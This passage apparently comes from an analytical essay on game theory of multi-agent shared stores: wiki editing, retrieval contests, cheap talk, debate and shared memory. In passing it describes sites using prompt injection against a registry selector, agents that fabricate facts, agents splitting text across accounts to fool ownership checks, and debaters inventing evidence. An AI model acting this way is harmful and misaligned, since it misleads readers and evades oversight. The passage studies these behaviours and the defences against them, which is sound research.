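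The correlation between the two was 0.873 from an article's second year onwards. The 2013 study covered only nine articles, and two assistants rated the effort behind each edit by hand. Its correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for individual articles and was 0.65 for all nine together.

The 2021 result is good evidence that people who make small edits tend to own more of an article. It is much weaker evidence that they are playing an equilibrium, because any theory in which ownership falls with edit size would predict a similar pattern. The 2013 paper suggests two such explanations: experts may need less effort to write text that lasts, and vandals may put in more effort than the people who undo their work with a click.

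The 2021 paper reports an average of 124.6 contributors per article, but 219,811 different people spread over 864 articles would average at least 254. The predictions also come from the formula that mishandles dropouts. That may be one reason Anand and colleagues found the model accurate only "up to a linear scaling factor", with errors of 11–16% on articles not used to fit it.

They justify entropy as the community's goal by its correlation of 0.82 with a machine-learning estimate of article quality. Having more contributors raises an article's maximum possible entropy, and they don't remove this effect by dividing each article's entropy by the highest value for any article. The correlation might therefore arise because popular articles attract both more editors and better editing. The correlation was 0.78 in a separate set of 96 articles whose quality librarians had judged, but the same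 objection could apply.

The study doesn't observe what happens when the rules become stricter. In a later version, *A game-theoretic analysis of Wikipedia's peer production*, Anand, Arazy and colleagues (2023) combine entropy measured from the data with article lengths calculated from the model. They conclude that a burden of about 6 keeps ownership evenly spread with very little loss of content, while a burden near 100 shortens articles a great deal. The average editing cost in that study was 6.8, so a burden of 6 nearly doubles the cost of a sentence. For identical contributors who care only about ownership, the formula implies 47% less content, which is a substantial loss. The case for light rules may still be right, but these numbers don't establish it.

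### When contributors also care about the article

The 2023 version gives each contributor a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The contributor puts $w_i$ on its own share and $1 - w_i$ on the total length of the article, which stands for comprehensiveness. The rule burden also applies only in proportion to $w_i$. The equilibrium has the same form as before, with an effective cost of

$$a_i = \frac{L\beta_i - 1}{w_i} + t + 1.$$

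If a sentence costs more than 1 to write, a more cooperative contributor has a higher effective cost and owns less, because the contributor gets little from ownership and the sentence costs more than it adds to the article.

The researchers estimated $w_i$ from a person's status on Wikipedia, from 0.1 for administrators to 0.9 for unregistered users. The correlation with measured ownership was 0.789. The richer model therefore did not fit better than the 2021 model, although the two papers used different measures of edit size.

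Another problem with this version is that the game has no equilibrium when the effective cost of writing is zero or negative, because a contributor then gains from every extra sentence however long the article already is. With $w_i = 0.5$ and no rule burden, this happens whenever a sentence costs 0.5 or less. People's costs are rarely that low, but a language-model agent's might be, and an owner who rewarded the agent for comprehensiveness could end up with a page that never stops growing.

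### Applying the model to language-model agents

The share rule fits agents that edit a common page at least as well as it fits people, and the most obvious difference is that agents have a lower cost per unit of text. Suppose two people with costs of 1 share a page with an agent whose cost is 0.1. The agent ends up with about 90% of the page and each person with about 5%. Together they spend only 18% of the prize, compared with 67% if all three had equal costs, because the people write very little. Low spending can therefore be a sign that one writer has taken over the page. If all three were agents with a cost of 0.1, they would have equal shares and spend 67% of the prize, but they would write ten times as much text as three people would.

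An agent can write with less effort by skipping fact-checking as well as by being more skilled. Suppose two agents check their facts and spend 1 unit of effort per sentence, while a third makes things up and spends 0.5. The third agent ends up with 60% of the page and the other two with 20% each. If other editors delete half of what the third agent writes, each of its surviving sentences takes 1 unit of effort, and its share falls to a third. So in this model, accurate agents lose space to inaccurate ones unless editors delete enough false sentences to offset the effort saved by not checking. Anand and colleagues leave accuracy to future work, along with edits that target a particular rival's text.

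Entropy would be a poor safeguard here because an agent with 90% of a page could spread its text over nine accounts with 10% each, making the page seem to have many owners. Companies have already used multiple accounts to manipulate Wikipedia, and this is presumably easier for software. An operator would need to measure ownership by the firm behind each agent rather than by account.

Differences in cost can also keep a page from reaching equilibrium. Ghosh and Goldberg study contributors who take turns, each choosing its best response to what the others have written. If all costs are equal, the process quickly approaches the equilibrium. For example, if two agents each have a cost of 1 and one starts by contributing 0.1, the next choices are 0.216, 0.249 and 0.250, approaching the equilibrium of 0.25. If costs differ, the process may never converge, even with two agents. Working out the slopes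 of the two best responses shows that the equilibrium becomes unstable when one agent's cost is more than about 5.8 times the other's. The costs of an agent and a person editing the same page could easily differ by more than that.

One experiment tested language models under the same share rule, although they were bidding for a resource, not editing text. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running on Gemini Pro moved to the Nash equilibrium when prompted to consider only the current round. Another prompt covered ten rounds and included an explanation that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and costs would fall. Two agents with this prompt bid well below the equilibrium level of 0.5 and came close to the highest total payoff. On a wiki page, the same restraint would save the agents effort but leave readers with less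 text.

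## Competing to be retrieved

In many shared stores, such as a registry of tools or websites, each agent can edit or delete only its own entry. The agents compete for readers rather than space, because a search returns only a few entries and one that moves into the results pushes another out. A simple model of this contest often has no stable set of entries, although a platform can create one by adding entries of its own. In an experiment with 100 websites and real search requests, the entries did stabilize. By then, the sites that rewrote their entries had gained exposure, but readers had slightly worse sources than if no site had rewritten anything.

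### One entry, many queries

*Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which $n$ agents each write one entry and readers send $m$ different queries. Each agent divides up to one unit of focus among the queries, so its entry is a list $(d^1, \dots, d^m)$ of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. The entry's score on a query rises with the focus it gives that query, up to a peak $p$, and then falls, because search systems often penalise text that repeats a query's words too much. The agent with the highest score on a query earns one point, and agents that tie for the highest score share it.

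Suppose two agents compete for three queries worth one point each, and $p = 1$, so that more focus is always better. This game has no pure equilibrium. If A writes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, B can write (0, 0.5, 0.5) and win the last two queries. B can win two queries against any entry by ignoring the query on which A has the most focus and slightly exceeding A's focus on the other two, which takes at most a little more than two-thirds of a unit. A can reply to B's entry in the same way, so both agents would need at least 2 points in a pure equilibrium, which is impossible with only 3 points available.

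A lower peak can make the game stable. If $p = 1/2$, it is an equilibrium for both agents to write (½, ½, 0). Neither can outscore the other on the first two queries, because both already have the best possible score. An agent that moved a little focus to the third query would gain half a point there and lose half a point on one of the others. When there are fewer agents than queries, Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists exactly when

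$$p \le \frac{1}{\lceil 2m/n - 1 \rceil},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With at least as many agents as queries, one always exists. For ten agents and 40 queries, the condition is $p \le 1/7$, so an entry would have to get its best score on a query with no more than a seventh of its focus there. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, note that more variations of a query can make equilibrium unattainable. This is a problem for stores whose readers are themselves agents, since software can easily phrase one question in dozens of ways.

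Even when a pure equilibrium exists, agents that take turns improving their entries may never reach it. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues give this example with two agents, three queries and $p = 1/2$:

| Move | Agent 1's entry | Agent 2's entry | Queries the mover wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | – |
| Agent 2 rewrites | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 3 |
| Agent 1 rewrites | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 |
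| Agent 2 rewrites | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.3) | 2 |

The last row is the same as the first, but with the two agents swapped and the first and third queries swapped. The agents can therefore keep rewriting forever, even though every move is a best response.

### Entries that the platform adds

The game is a version of Colonel Blotto, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. In Colonel Blotto, commanders divide their troops among battlefields. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) makes this connection and proposes a remedy that does not change the ranking rule. The platform adds a few fixed entries of its own, which set the minimum focus an agent needs to win each query. An agent's entry wins any tie with a platform entry.

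In the example with $p = 1$, suppose the platform adds the entries (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, ½). An agent now needs a focus of at least ½ to win a query, so it can win at most two. The agents are in equilibrium when A writes (½, ½, 0) and B writes (0, ½, ½). Each wins one query alone and shares the middle one, for 1.5 points. If A put more than ½ on the middle query, it would have less than ½ left for the first. It would lose that query to the platform's entry and get only 1 point. Slightly exceeding a rival on two queries no longer works because it takes more than one unit of focus.

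Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that the platform never needs to add more than $n$ entries, however many queries there are. If the platform sets the same minimum for every query, at the right level, agents that take turns making best responses always reach an equilibrium. But if the minimum in the example were slightly more than ½, each agent could win only one query, and readers who sent the third query would get the platform's filler.

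The platform could get the same result without filler by not returning entries below the minimum. Either way, it needs the number of agents and queries. The model also measures user welfare by how close the winning entry's focus is to the peak on the worst-served query, so a false entry counts as much as an equally focused true one.

### How language models behave in ranking contests

Experiments with language models have mostly used a single query. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which four or five agents rewrite their documents for up to 30 rounds. The agents see each other's documents and the past rankings but don't know the ranking rule. Copying the last winner is a sensible strategy because the past rankings are their only clue to the rule.

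The agents' documents grew more alike over the rounds and were more similar than those in a comparable contest among students. When the agents ran on Gemma 2, only about half of the five documents were still distinct by the end. The choice of language model affected the contest more than the choice of ranking rule.

It isn't clear how much of this sameness came from competition. All the agents in a contest ran on the same small model and differed only in the personas in their prompts, so they might have written similar documents anyway. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues also ran contests among students and found that copying was less pronounced when the students could use AI tools.

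In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) used the simulator to train agents to win. They ran contests between copies of a model, then trained the model to favour the kind of document that came first over the kind that came last. The best trained agent, a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, won 60% of rounds against four untrained agents built on other models. The best of its rivals won 11%, and chance would give each agent 20%. An agent trained only on rankings of its own drafts won 29%, so much of the advantage came from training on contests with rivals. If all five agents had the same training, however, each would still win 20% of rounds on average. When the researchers added more trained agents to a contest, the documents generally became more alike and their ranking scores did not change significantly.

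The *RLRF* experiments also measured faithfulness, roughly the share of sentences in a rewritten document that follow from the original. It fell over the 30 rounds, although the trained agent stayed more faithful than the untrained ones in most rounds. In a separate one-round test, students scored 0.79, the trained agent 0.41 and the same model without training 0.35. Among larger untrained models, Llama with 70 billion parameters matched the students and Gemma with 27 billion scored 0.94. The loss of faithfulness may therefore be mostly a weakness of small models. The measure also penalises new sentences that are true. Readers may have gained from the contest, because human judges found the untrained agents' documents more relevant to the query after 30 rounds than after one.

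*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that competing documents became almost no more similar with newer models. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, and a statistical model identified the five features most closely associated with a top ranking, such as length or the density of citations. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to match the winners on those features. Over 20 rounds, the average similarity between documents competing for the same query changed by no more than 0.014 in any of six domains, on a scale where 1 means identical. One likely reason is that the rewriting model received targets for a few features instead of a winning document to copy.

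The ranking did become a weaker guide to quality. Gao and colleagues had a separate model score the documents' quality, then measured the correlation between these scores and how closely each document matched the winning features. The correlation fell in all six domains, for example from 0.20 to 0.10 for web pages. In three of the domains, it fell much less or not at all when the rewriting aimed at randomly chosen features instead. Average quality stayed about the same in several domains and rose in one. So competition for rank can make a ranking less informative even if the documents don't get worse or more alike. The correlation was weak to begin with, though, so readers lost little information about quality.

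### The WildRegistry experiment

An agent's gain from optimising its entry also depends on how many others do the same. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) examines *generative engine optimisation*, the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI search systems cite them more. It reports that when 80% of competitors optimised, pages using a single technique were less visible than unoptimised pages had been when nobody optimised. A survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), concludes that tests with one optimiser can't predict what happens in equilibrium.

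Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, tested many optimisers at once. They built WildRegistry, a simulated market of 100 real websites with about 18.4 million documents in total. Each site has its own agent and a profile of up to 75 words. For each request, a selector reads the profiles and picks five sites without seeing their documents. Those sites' agents search their own collections and return what they find, and another agent writes an answer with a ranked list of citations. All of these agents run on DeepSeek V4-Flash.

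The requests are real queries to DeepResearchGym, a search service for AI research agents, and the simulation replays them in their original order, with one round per day. The main run covers 60 active days and 4,675 requests. Ten of the 100 sites can rewrite their profiles after every round, using only their own records of which requests they received, what they returned and whether the answer cited it. These ten can each add up to eight terms from their records to their profiles, while the other sites' profiles never change. For example, Academia.edu, whose profile described a social network for academics, added that readers should consider it for requests involving "research, sustainability".

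Guo and colleagues compared this run with one in which all 100 profiles stayed fixed. A site's exposure is its share of the citations in an answer, with higher-ranked citations counting for more. The ten rewriting sites had a total exposure of 7.60 per 100 requests, 48.6% more than the 5.11 they had when profiles stayed fixed. Selection quality, which compares the relevance of the five chosen sites with the best possible choice on a scale of 0 to 100, was 50.66 instead of 51.91. It was 2.66 points lower on requests for which none of the ten sites had relevant material, and hardly changed on the others.

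The loss is small and varies in size. In two repeats of the full 60-day run, quality was 0.40 and 1.15 points below the fixed-profile run, compared with 1.25 in the main run. In a shorter test with a small Qwen model in every role, rewriting did not lower quality. But more rewriting sites seem to do more harm. Over 30 days, ten rewriting sites reduced quality by 1.60 points and thirty reduced it by 2.46.

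### Why more exposure can leave readers worse off

The exposure in each answer always adds up to 1, so one site can gain only what others lose. Suppose a rewritten profile moves a share $\alpha$ of an answer's citations from a source of relevance $r^-$ to one of relevance $r^+$. The rewriting site gains $\alpha$, the displaced site loses $\alpha$, and the relevance of the answer changes by

$$\alpha\,(r^+ - r^-).$$

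If a site's document has relevance 1 and replaces a source of relevance 3 in 0.3 of an answer, the site gains 0.3 of exposure and the reader loses 0.6 of relevance. The site would gain the same exposure if its document were more relevant than the source, so exposure gives it no reason to avoid requests it can't serve well.

If welfare includes all 100 sites, the gains and losses in exposure cancel, leaving only the effect on readers. This is like the slanting game when an author's extra sales come entirely from its rivals. Guo and colleagues instead count the exposure of only the ten rewriting sites, reasoning that the other ninety take no action in the game. Their combined "Welfare Gain" score therefore counts exposure taken from those ninety as a benefit, so it is safer to look at quality and exposure separately.

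### A resting point is not yet a Nash equilibrium

The ten sites rewrote their profiles often at first and then almost stopped. A site's set of added terms changed on 38.9% of site-days (one site on one day) during the first third of the run, but on only 2.5%, or five of 200, over the last 20 days. Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium. They use the term when, over those 20 days, terms change on at most 5% of site-days and the average difference between a site's sets of terms on consecutive days is at most 0.02, on a scale where 0 means identical.

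Let $T$ be the procedure that rewrites a profile, $\rho_w$ site $w$'s profile and $h_w$ its records. The test checks that

$$T(\rho_w, h_w) \approx \rho_w$$

for the rewriting sites. A Nash equilibrium requires something different, that no site could gain exposure by switching alone to any other profile it could write. A rewriting procedure can stop because it has run out of ideas, even if a better profile exists. Here it could only reuse terms from a site's own records, so a site would never discover that it could win a kind of request it had never received.

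Testing for a Nash equilibrium requires changing one site's strategy while holding the others fixed, which Guo and colleagues say they did not do. They did compare rewriting with four other ways of writing a profile, such as adding keywords, and rewriting brought the most exposure. But all ten sites switched together, so the comparison doesn't show what one site would gain by switching alone.

Another of their results suggests that the resting point was not a Nash equilibrium, at least if sites can write whatever they like. When the sites put instructions to the selector in their profiles, an attack known as prompt injection, they got 2.38 times the exposure that ordinary rewriting gave them. With a filter that checks profiles at registration, sites no longer gained from the attack. Whether the profiles are in equilibrium therefore depends on what the registry lets sites write. The measured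 harm is still real, but a site with a better rewriting procedure might still disturb the resting point.

### Delivery-Evidence Credit

The selector has to rely on the profiles because it chooses sites before seeing their documents. Guo and colleagues' remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit (DEC), gives the selector a record of what each site has delivered. DEC has two parts, Credit and Withhold.

Before the selector chooses, Credit looks for earlier requests with a similar need and checks whether their answers cited any of a site's documents whose titles fit the current request. If so, it adds a short note to that site's profile with the earlier request and the titles of the documents used in the answer. The note contains no score or recommendation.

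Withhold works after the selector has chosen but before the sites search. It removes a site if all of the following are true:

- The site has changed its profile since it registered.
- The selector has picked it at least twice for similar requests.
- No answer to a similar request has ever cited it.

Withhold can fill one of the freed places with the next site in the selector's ranking that has been cited before. The removal applies only to the current request, and a site that returns to its original profile is no longer subject to it. For one request, about the history of golf tourism in Spain, Withhold replaced the selector's pick, Academia.edu, with the Guardian, and the quality score rose from 75.73 to 81.91.

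Guo and colleagues ran the 60 days again with each part alone and with both:

| Run | Selection quality | Quality of cited documents | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
| Rewriting | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting, with Withhold | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 |
| Rewriting, with Credit | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 |
| Rewriting, with both (DEC) | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

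Selection quality was higher with DEC than with fixed profiles, and the ten sites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained by rewriting. Credit accounted for most of the improvement in quality. Withhold did little alone, since it can remove a poor choice but provides no evidence for a better one. Adding Withhold to Credit also gave the ten sites more exposure, which is surprising because the penalty applies only to sites that rewrite. With both, answers cited a site 52% of the time when the selector picked it, compared with 48% under Credit alone.

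DEC also changed what the sites wrote. Guo and colleagues call a term in a profile unbacked if no answer to an earlier request for that kind of information cited the site. At the end of the run, the share of unbacked terms was 43.8% lower with DEC than without it. The sites still pursued exposure, but they drew their terms from their records, which now contained more requests they had served well. To check whether the profiles themselves had improved, the researchers gave the same selector both sets of profiles without any notes or removals. Its selection quality was 2.47 points higher with the profiles written under DEC.

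The comparison with fixed profiles favors DEC because the selector in the fixed-profile run had no delivery records. No run in the table combines fixed profiles with Credit, so the table can't show whether readers are better off when sites rewrite their profiles under DEC than when no site rewrites and the selector still has the records.

The improvement over rewriting without DEC is better supported, since it appeared in both repeats and in another run without the eight-term limit. The last column below compares each run's exposure gain with the fixed-profile figure of 5.11.

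| Run | Quality without DEC | Quality with DEC | Exposure without DEC | Exposure with DEC | Exposure gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 50.66 | 52.80 | 7.60 | 7.34 | 90% |
| First repeat | 51.51 | 52.89 | 7.39 | 7.01 | 83% |
| Second repeat | 50.76 | 52.76 | 7.89 | 6.87 | 63% |
| No limit on terms | 49.68 | 51.21 | 6.89 | 7.09 | 111% |

Without the limit on terms, DEC recovered most of the lost quality but left it below the 51.91 of the fixed-profile run. The same happened in a 30-day test in which the ten sites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles. Quality was 50.94 without DEC, 51.97 with it, and 52.61 when all profiles stayed fixed. The sites also kept less than half of their exposure gain. DEC may therefore work less well as sites get more ways to compete.

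DEC uses citations as evidence of delivery. A citation shows that an answer used a document, but not that the document was accurate, so a site whose false documents often got into answers would earn Credit notes as easily as an honest one.

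## Slanted and false entries, and readers who stop trusting the store

A false entry benefits its author only if readers believe it. That belief was built into the slanting game, where each slanted description brought its author a fixed amount of extra business. But readers who know that authors have something to sell may discount what they read or, in the extreme case, ignore the store. Economists study this problem as cheap talk, communication in which sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and nobody can verify what it says. Many entries in an open store come close to this, because an agent can write a false sentence as easily as a true one.

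### How much a biased author can convey

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved the standard model. An author knows a number $t$. A reader who doesn't know it sees the author's message and chooses an action $a$. Suppose $t$ is a tool's success rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the share of its work that the reader gives to the tool. The reader wants $a$ to match $t$, and the author wants $a$ to be higher by $\delta$:

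$$u_{\text{reader}} = -(a-t)^2, \qquad u_{\text{author}} = -(a-t-\delta)^2.$$

The bias $\delta$ measures the conflict of interest. With any positive bias, exact reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the reader believed the author's reports, the author would add $\delta$ to each one. In equilibrium, the author reveals only which of several ranges contains $t$, and the reader responds with the midpoint of that range. If $t$ is on the boundary between two ranges, the author must be indifferent between naming one or the other, so $t + \delta$ must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range is therefore $4\delta$ wider than the one below it.

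With $\delta = 0.05$, at most three ranges fit between 0 and 1. They run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, so the author can convey something like "poor", "fair" or "good". The top range is the widest because the author's upward bias makes high claims the least credible.

| Bias $\delta$ | Most ranges possible | Width of the top range | Reader's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
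| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one range and the reader learns nothing. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which the author's message doesn't depend on the truth and the reader ignores it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, even when author and reader want exactly the same thing. If readers ignore entries, authors have no reason to make them informative, and if entries are uninformative, readers are right to ignore them. (The original proof that equilibria take the form of ranges contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, put right. The theorem itself stands.)

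The author is also worse off because of its own bias. The reader's average action equals the average success rate, so tools get no more work overall than under honest reporting. The author's expected loss is the reader's mean squared error plus $\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0.1$ this is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the author could commit to reporting the exact number.

A seller in a registry may have a stronger conflict of interest than this, because it wants readers to pick its tool however good the tool is. Sobel shows that if authors prefer the same action whatever they know, then, ties aside, the reader takes only one action in equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the author's and reader's interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as babbling.

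A store with several informed authors can do better than a store with one. Suppose two agents both know $t$ and report it at the same time. The reader believes the reports if they match and otherwise chooses an action that both agents dislike. Neither agent then gains by lying alone, provided their biases are small compared with the range of actions open to the reader. This works only if the merge rule keeps both reports and the agents cannot agree on the same lie, as two agents with one owner could.

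Unforgeable evidence changes the result much more. Suppose each seller can either publish real test results or stay silent. The seller with the best results publishes them. Readers then infer that a silent seller is not the best, so the next best seller publishes too, and so on. As Sobel notes, this argument requires authors and readers to agree on which results are better.

### The trust threshold

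Most stores have a mix of honest and self-interested authors, and readers often can't tell them apart. Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.3. A share $h$ of authors are honest and write "yes" only if the claim is true, and "no" otherwise. The rest are self-interested and always write "yes". By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees "yes" should believe the claim with probability

$$p = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7(1-h)}.$$

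If the reader gains 1 by acting on a true claim and loses 1 by acting on a false one, it should act when $p$ is at least one half. That requires $h \ge 4/7$, or about 57% honest authors.

Above the threshold, the store is worth $0.7h - 0.4$ per claim to the reader. This is 0.3 if all authors are honest, 0.16 if 80% are, and 0 at the threshold. Below the threshold, the reader ignores every "yes", including the true ones from honest authors. With $h = 0.5$, the reader gets nothing from the store, although the honest authors' entries would be worth 0.15 per claim if the reader could identify them.

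As more authors become self-interested, the reader's loss grows gradually, but the authors lose their influence all at once. In a store with ten authors, six of them honest, the reader acts on every "yes", so the four self-interested authors always get what they want. If one honest author becomes self-interested, $h$ falls to 0.5 and the reader stops acting on anyone's entries. Readers' trust is a common-pool resource that self-interested authors can use up. They would do better as a group if they wrote fewer false entries, but no single author has a reason to, since readers can't tell which authors are doing so.

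The threshold depends heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. For a prior probability $q$ below one half, it is

$$h^* = \frac{1-2q}{1-q},$$

which is 89% for a prior of 0.1, 75% for 0.2 and 33% for 0.4. Surprising claims, which would be the most useful if true, are the first that readers stop believing. With a prior above one half, the reader acts even without an entry, and the useful message is "no". Only honest authors write it, so the reader can always believe it, and the store has some value however few honest authors it has.

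Now let the reader check a "yes" before acting, at a cost of $k$. Checking gives an expected payoff of $p - k$, acting unchecked gives $2p - 1$, and ignoring the entry gives 0. The reader should therefore check when $p$ is between $k$ and $1-k$. With the prior back at 0.3, the honest share determines what the reader does:

| Cost of checking | Ignores "yes" | Checks "yes" | Acts without checking |
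|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | up to 95% honest | above 95% |
| 0.2 | never | up to 89% honest | above 89% |
| 0.4 | below 36% honest | 36% to 71% | above 71% |
| 0.5 or more | below 57% honest | never | above 57% |

When checking a claim lowers the reader's payoff only slightly, the store stays useful with far fewer honest authors, though the reader then takes less on trust. If a check lowers the payoff by 0.2, the reader would check the claim even without a store. With the store, the reader can skip claims that honest authors have already marked "no". When half the authors are honest, this avoids 35% of checks, a gain of 0.07 per claim.

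These calculations hold the authors' behaviour fixed. Moreno de Barreda extended the cheap-talk model by giving the reader some independent information about the truth. With the squared-error payoffs used above, the author may respond by conveying less. In a wide range of cases, the reader's own information doesn't make up for this loss, and both author and reader end up worse off.

A filter can also restore trust. If it removes a share $r$ of the false "yes" entries and none of the true ones, the reader should act when

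$$0.7(1-h)(1-r) \le 0.3.$$

If half the authors are honest, catching one false entry in seven is enough to make the remaining entries worth reading, but if none are honest, the filter has to catch four in seven. The filter doesn't give anyone a reason to write truthfully, and it is hard to build one without relying on agents that have their own reasons to approve or reject an entry.

### Having agents argue over a claim

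One possible filter is a debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model a yes-or-no question on which each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side. The judge starts with the debaters' initial answers, $X_0$, and then reads their messages. Let $R_0$ be the lowest error rate that a judge could achieve from $X_0$ alone, and let $V$ be the error rate of the best judge in the equilibrium that is worst for it. Their proposition is that

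$$V = R_0.$$

A judge can always ignore the debate, so $V$ is at most $R_0$. In the other direction, the debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, not on the truth. Whatever rule the judge uses, there is a babbling equilibrium in which both debaters argue the same way whether their side is right or wrong, and the judge learns nothing. The proposition doesn't rule out better equilibria, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments by others in which competitive debate did help judges. The argument also holds only if false evidence is as easy to produce as true evidence, so it would fail if the judge could verify what the debaters presented.

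Chen and colleagues compare competition between debaters with two alternatives, consensus-seeking and their own collaborative protocol. Debaters who seek consensus may drop the most informative disagreements. In the collaborative protocol, debaters aim to add true information that the other missed, and must support claims with quotations that the system checks against the source. The paper ranks collaboration first and competition last, but the ranking uses the worst equilibrium for competition and the best for the other two, so it doesn't prove that competition is worse in general.

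The main experiments asked models to find errors in GPT-4's answers on three kinds of task. The F2 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, giving more weight to the errors found. The first debater's model also served as judge. These are averages over ten runs:

| Debaters (judge's model first) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
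|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better model alone. The transcripts contained fabricated evidence and overconfident claims, and the judges believed some of them. Babbling can't explain the lower scores, because a judge could have ignored uninformative messages without scoring lower. The judges resemble a reader in the trust example that keeps acting on every "yes" when no author is honest, and loses 0.4 per claim.

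The collaborative protocol also skipped the debate whenever the two initial answers agreed, while the competitive one required a debate in every case. Adding the skip rule to competitive debate raised its scores, but they stayed below the collaborative scores for every pair. The incentives were only instructions in a prompt, and the protocols differed in other ways, such as the checked quotations. The gain from collaboration was small, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with Mistral Small as a partner than alone. The debaters were older models, and newer ones might be harder to mislead or more persuasive. A persistent store could do more damage than a debate, because a false claim that one judge accepts stays there for later readers.

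### EquiMem's zero-trust memory game

Meng and colleagues designed *EQUIMEM* for agents that debate over several rounds and share a memory. They call its voting game "zero-trust" because they don't assume that any agent is honest. One agent, the contributor, proposes an update. The others, the auditors, see the update and the current memory before they vote. A rule such as majority vote determines whether the update enters the memory.

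The contributor's payoff is

$$u_c = \Pr[\text{accepted}] \times I - D,$$

where $I$ is the update's influence on later searches and reasoning, and $D$, between 0 and 1, is how detectable it is as inconsistent with the memory. Auditor $i$ receives

$$u_i = \text{Align} - c_i z_i,$$

where Align, between −1 and 1, is how well the update fits the memory, $c_i$ is the effort of examining it, and $z_i$ is 1 if the auditor does so and 0 if not.

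Meng and colleagues use Nash's theorem to prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium. They also describe three kinds of bad equilibrium. Auditors may save effort by approving every update without reading it, a majority that stands to benefit separately may approve a bad update, or a majority that wants to limit the contributor's influence may reject good updates.

The reasoning about unread approval is familiar from elections, where a vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If each of the other auditors approves half the time, this happens 37.5% of the time with five auditors and 8% with 101, so examining an update is less worthwhile in a larger group. But in the payoff as written, Align doesn't depend on the vote. An auditor gets as much from rejecting everything unread as from approving everything unread, so the paper's claim that universal approval is the unique equilibrium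 doesn't follow.

The remedy is to stop counting votes. *EQUIMEM* gives each update a score $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is at least the median of recently accepted ones. In a vector database, the score has two parts:

- **Detection.** The system counts how many existing entries lie close to the new one. An entry in an unusually crowded region would appear in many searches, so it gets a lower score.
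- **Alignment.** The system picks at random one search that each auditor was going to run anyway. It compares the results with and without the new entry, and the score falls as the results change more.

The total score is $\rho = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{detect}} \times \rho_{\text{align}}}$, so an update needs a reasonable score on both parts. For memories stored as a network of linked facts, the system instead checks whether a new link fits the existing links and the paths that auditors are following. Accepted entries keep their scores as weights, so low-scoring entries are less likely to appear in later searches.

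In one example, an agent wrongly proposed that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.* An auditor's search for the film's director had returned Steven Spielberg, and the new entry would have displaced that result. The entry's detection score of 0.31 and alignment score of 0.18 gave a combined score of 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52, so the system rejected it. A language model that judged the entry without seeing the memory accepted it.

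Each auditor also has a credibility weight, which falls when its searches are invalid and recovers when they are valid. In the vector version, this weight multiplies the disruption found in the auditor's search. An auditor whose weight has fallen to 0 therefore still counts, as if its search results hadn't changed, and this raises the update's score.

### What the equilibrium contributes

Meng and colleagues use the equilibrium as a guide for designing the score, then define the payoffs in terms of that score, with $D = 1 - \rho$ and $\text{Align} = 2\rho - 1$. They don't derive the scoring rule by solving for the agents' best responses to their private utilities. In the slanting game, $d < b < nd$ made slanting both profitable and harmful. A seller in that game would care about sales, which appear in neither definition. The running system doesn't penalize contributors by $D$ or reward auditors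 by Align.

The main theoretical claim concerns the "integrity gap", the difference between the Align score of the best possible update and the expected Align score of the equilibrium update. With scoring in place of votes, the paper bounds the gap by

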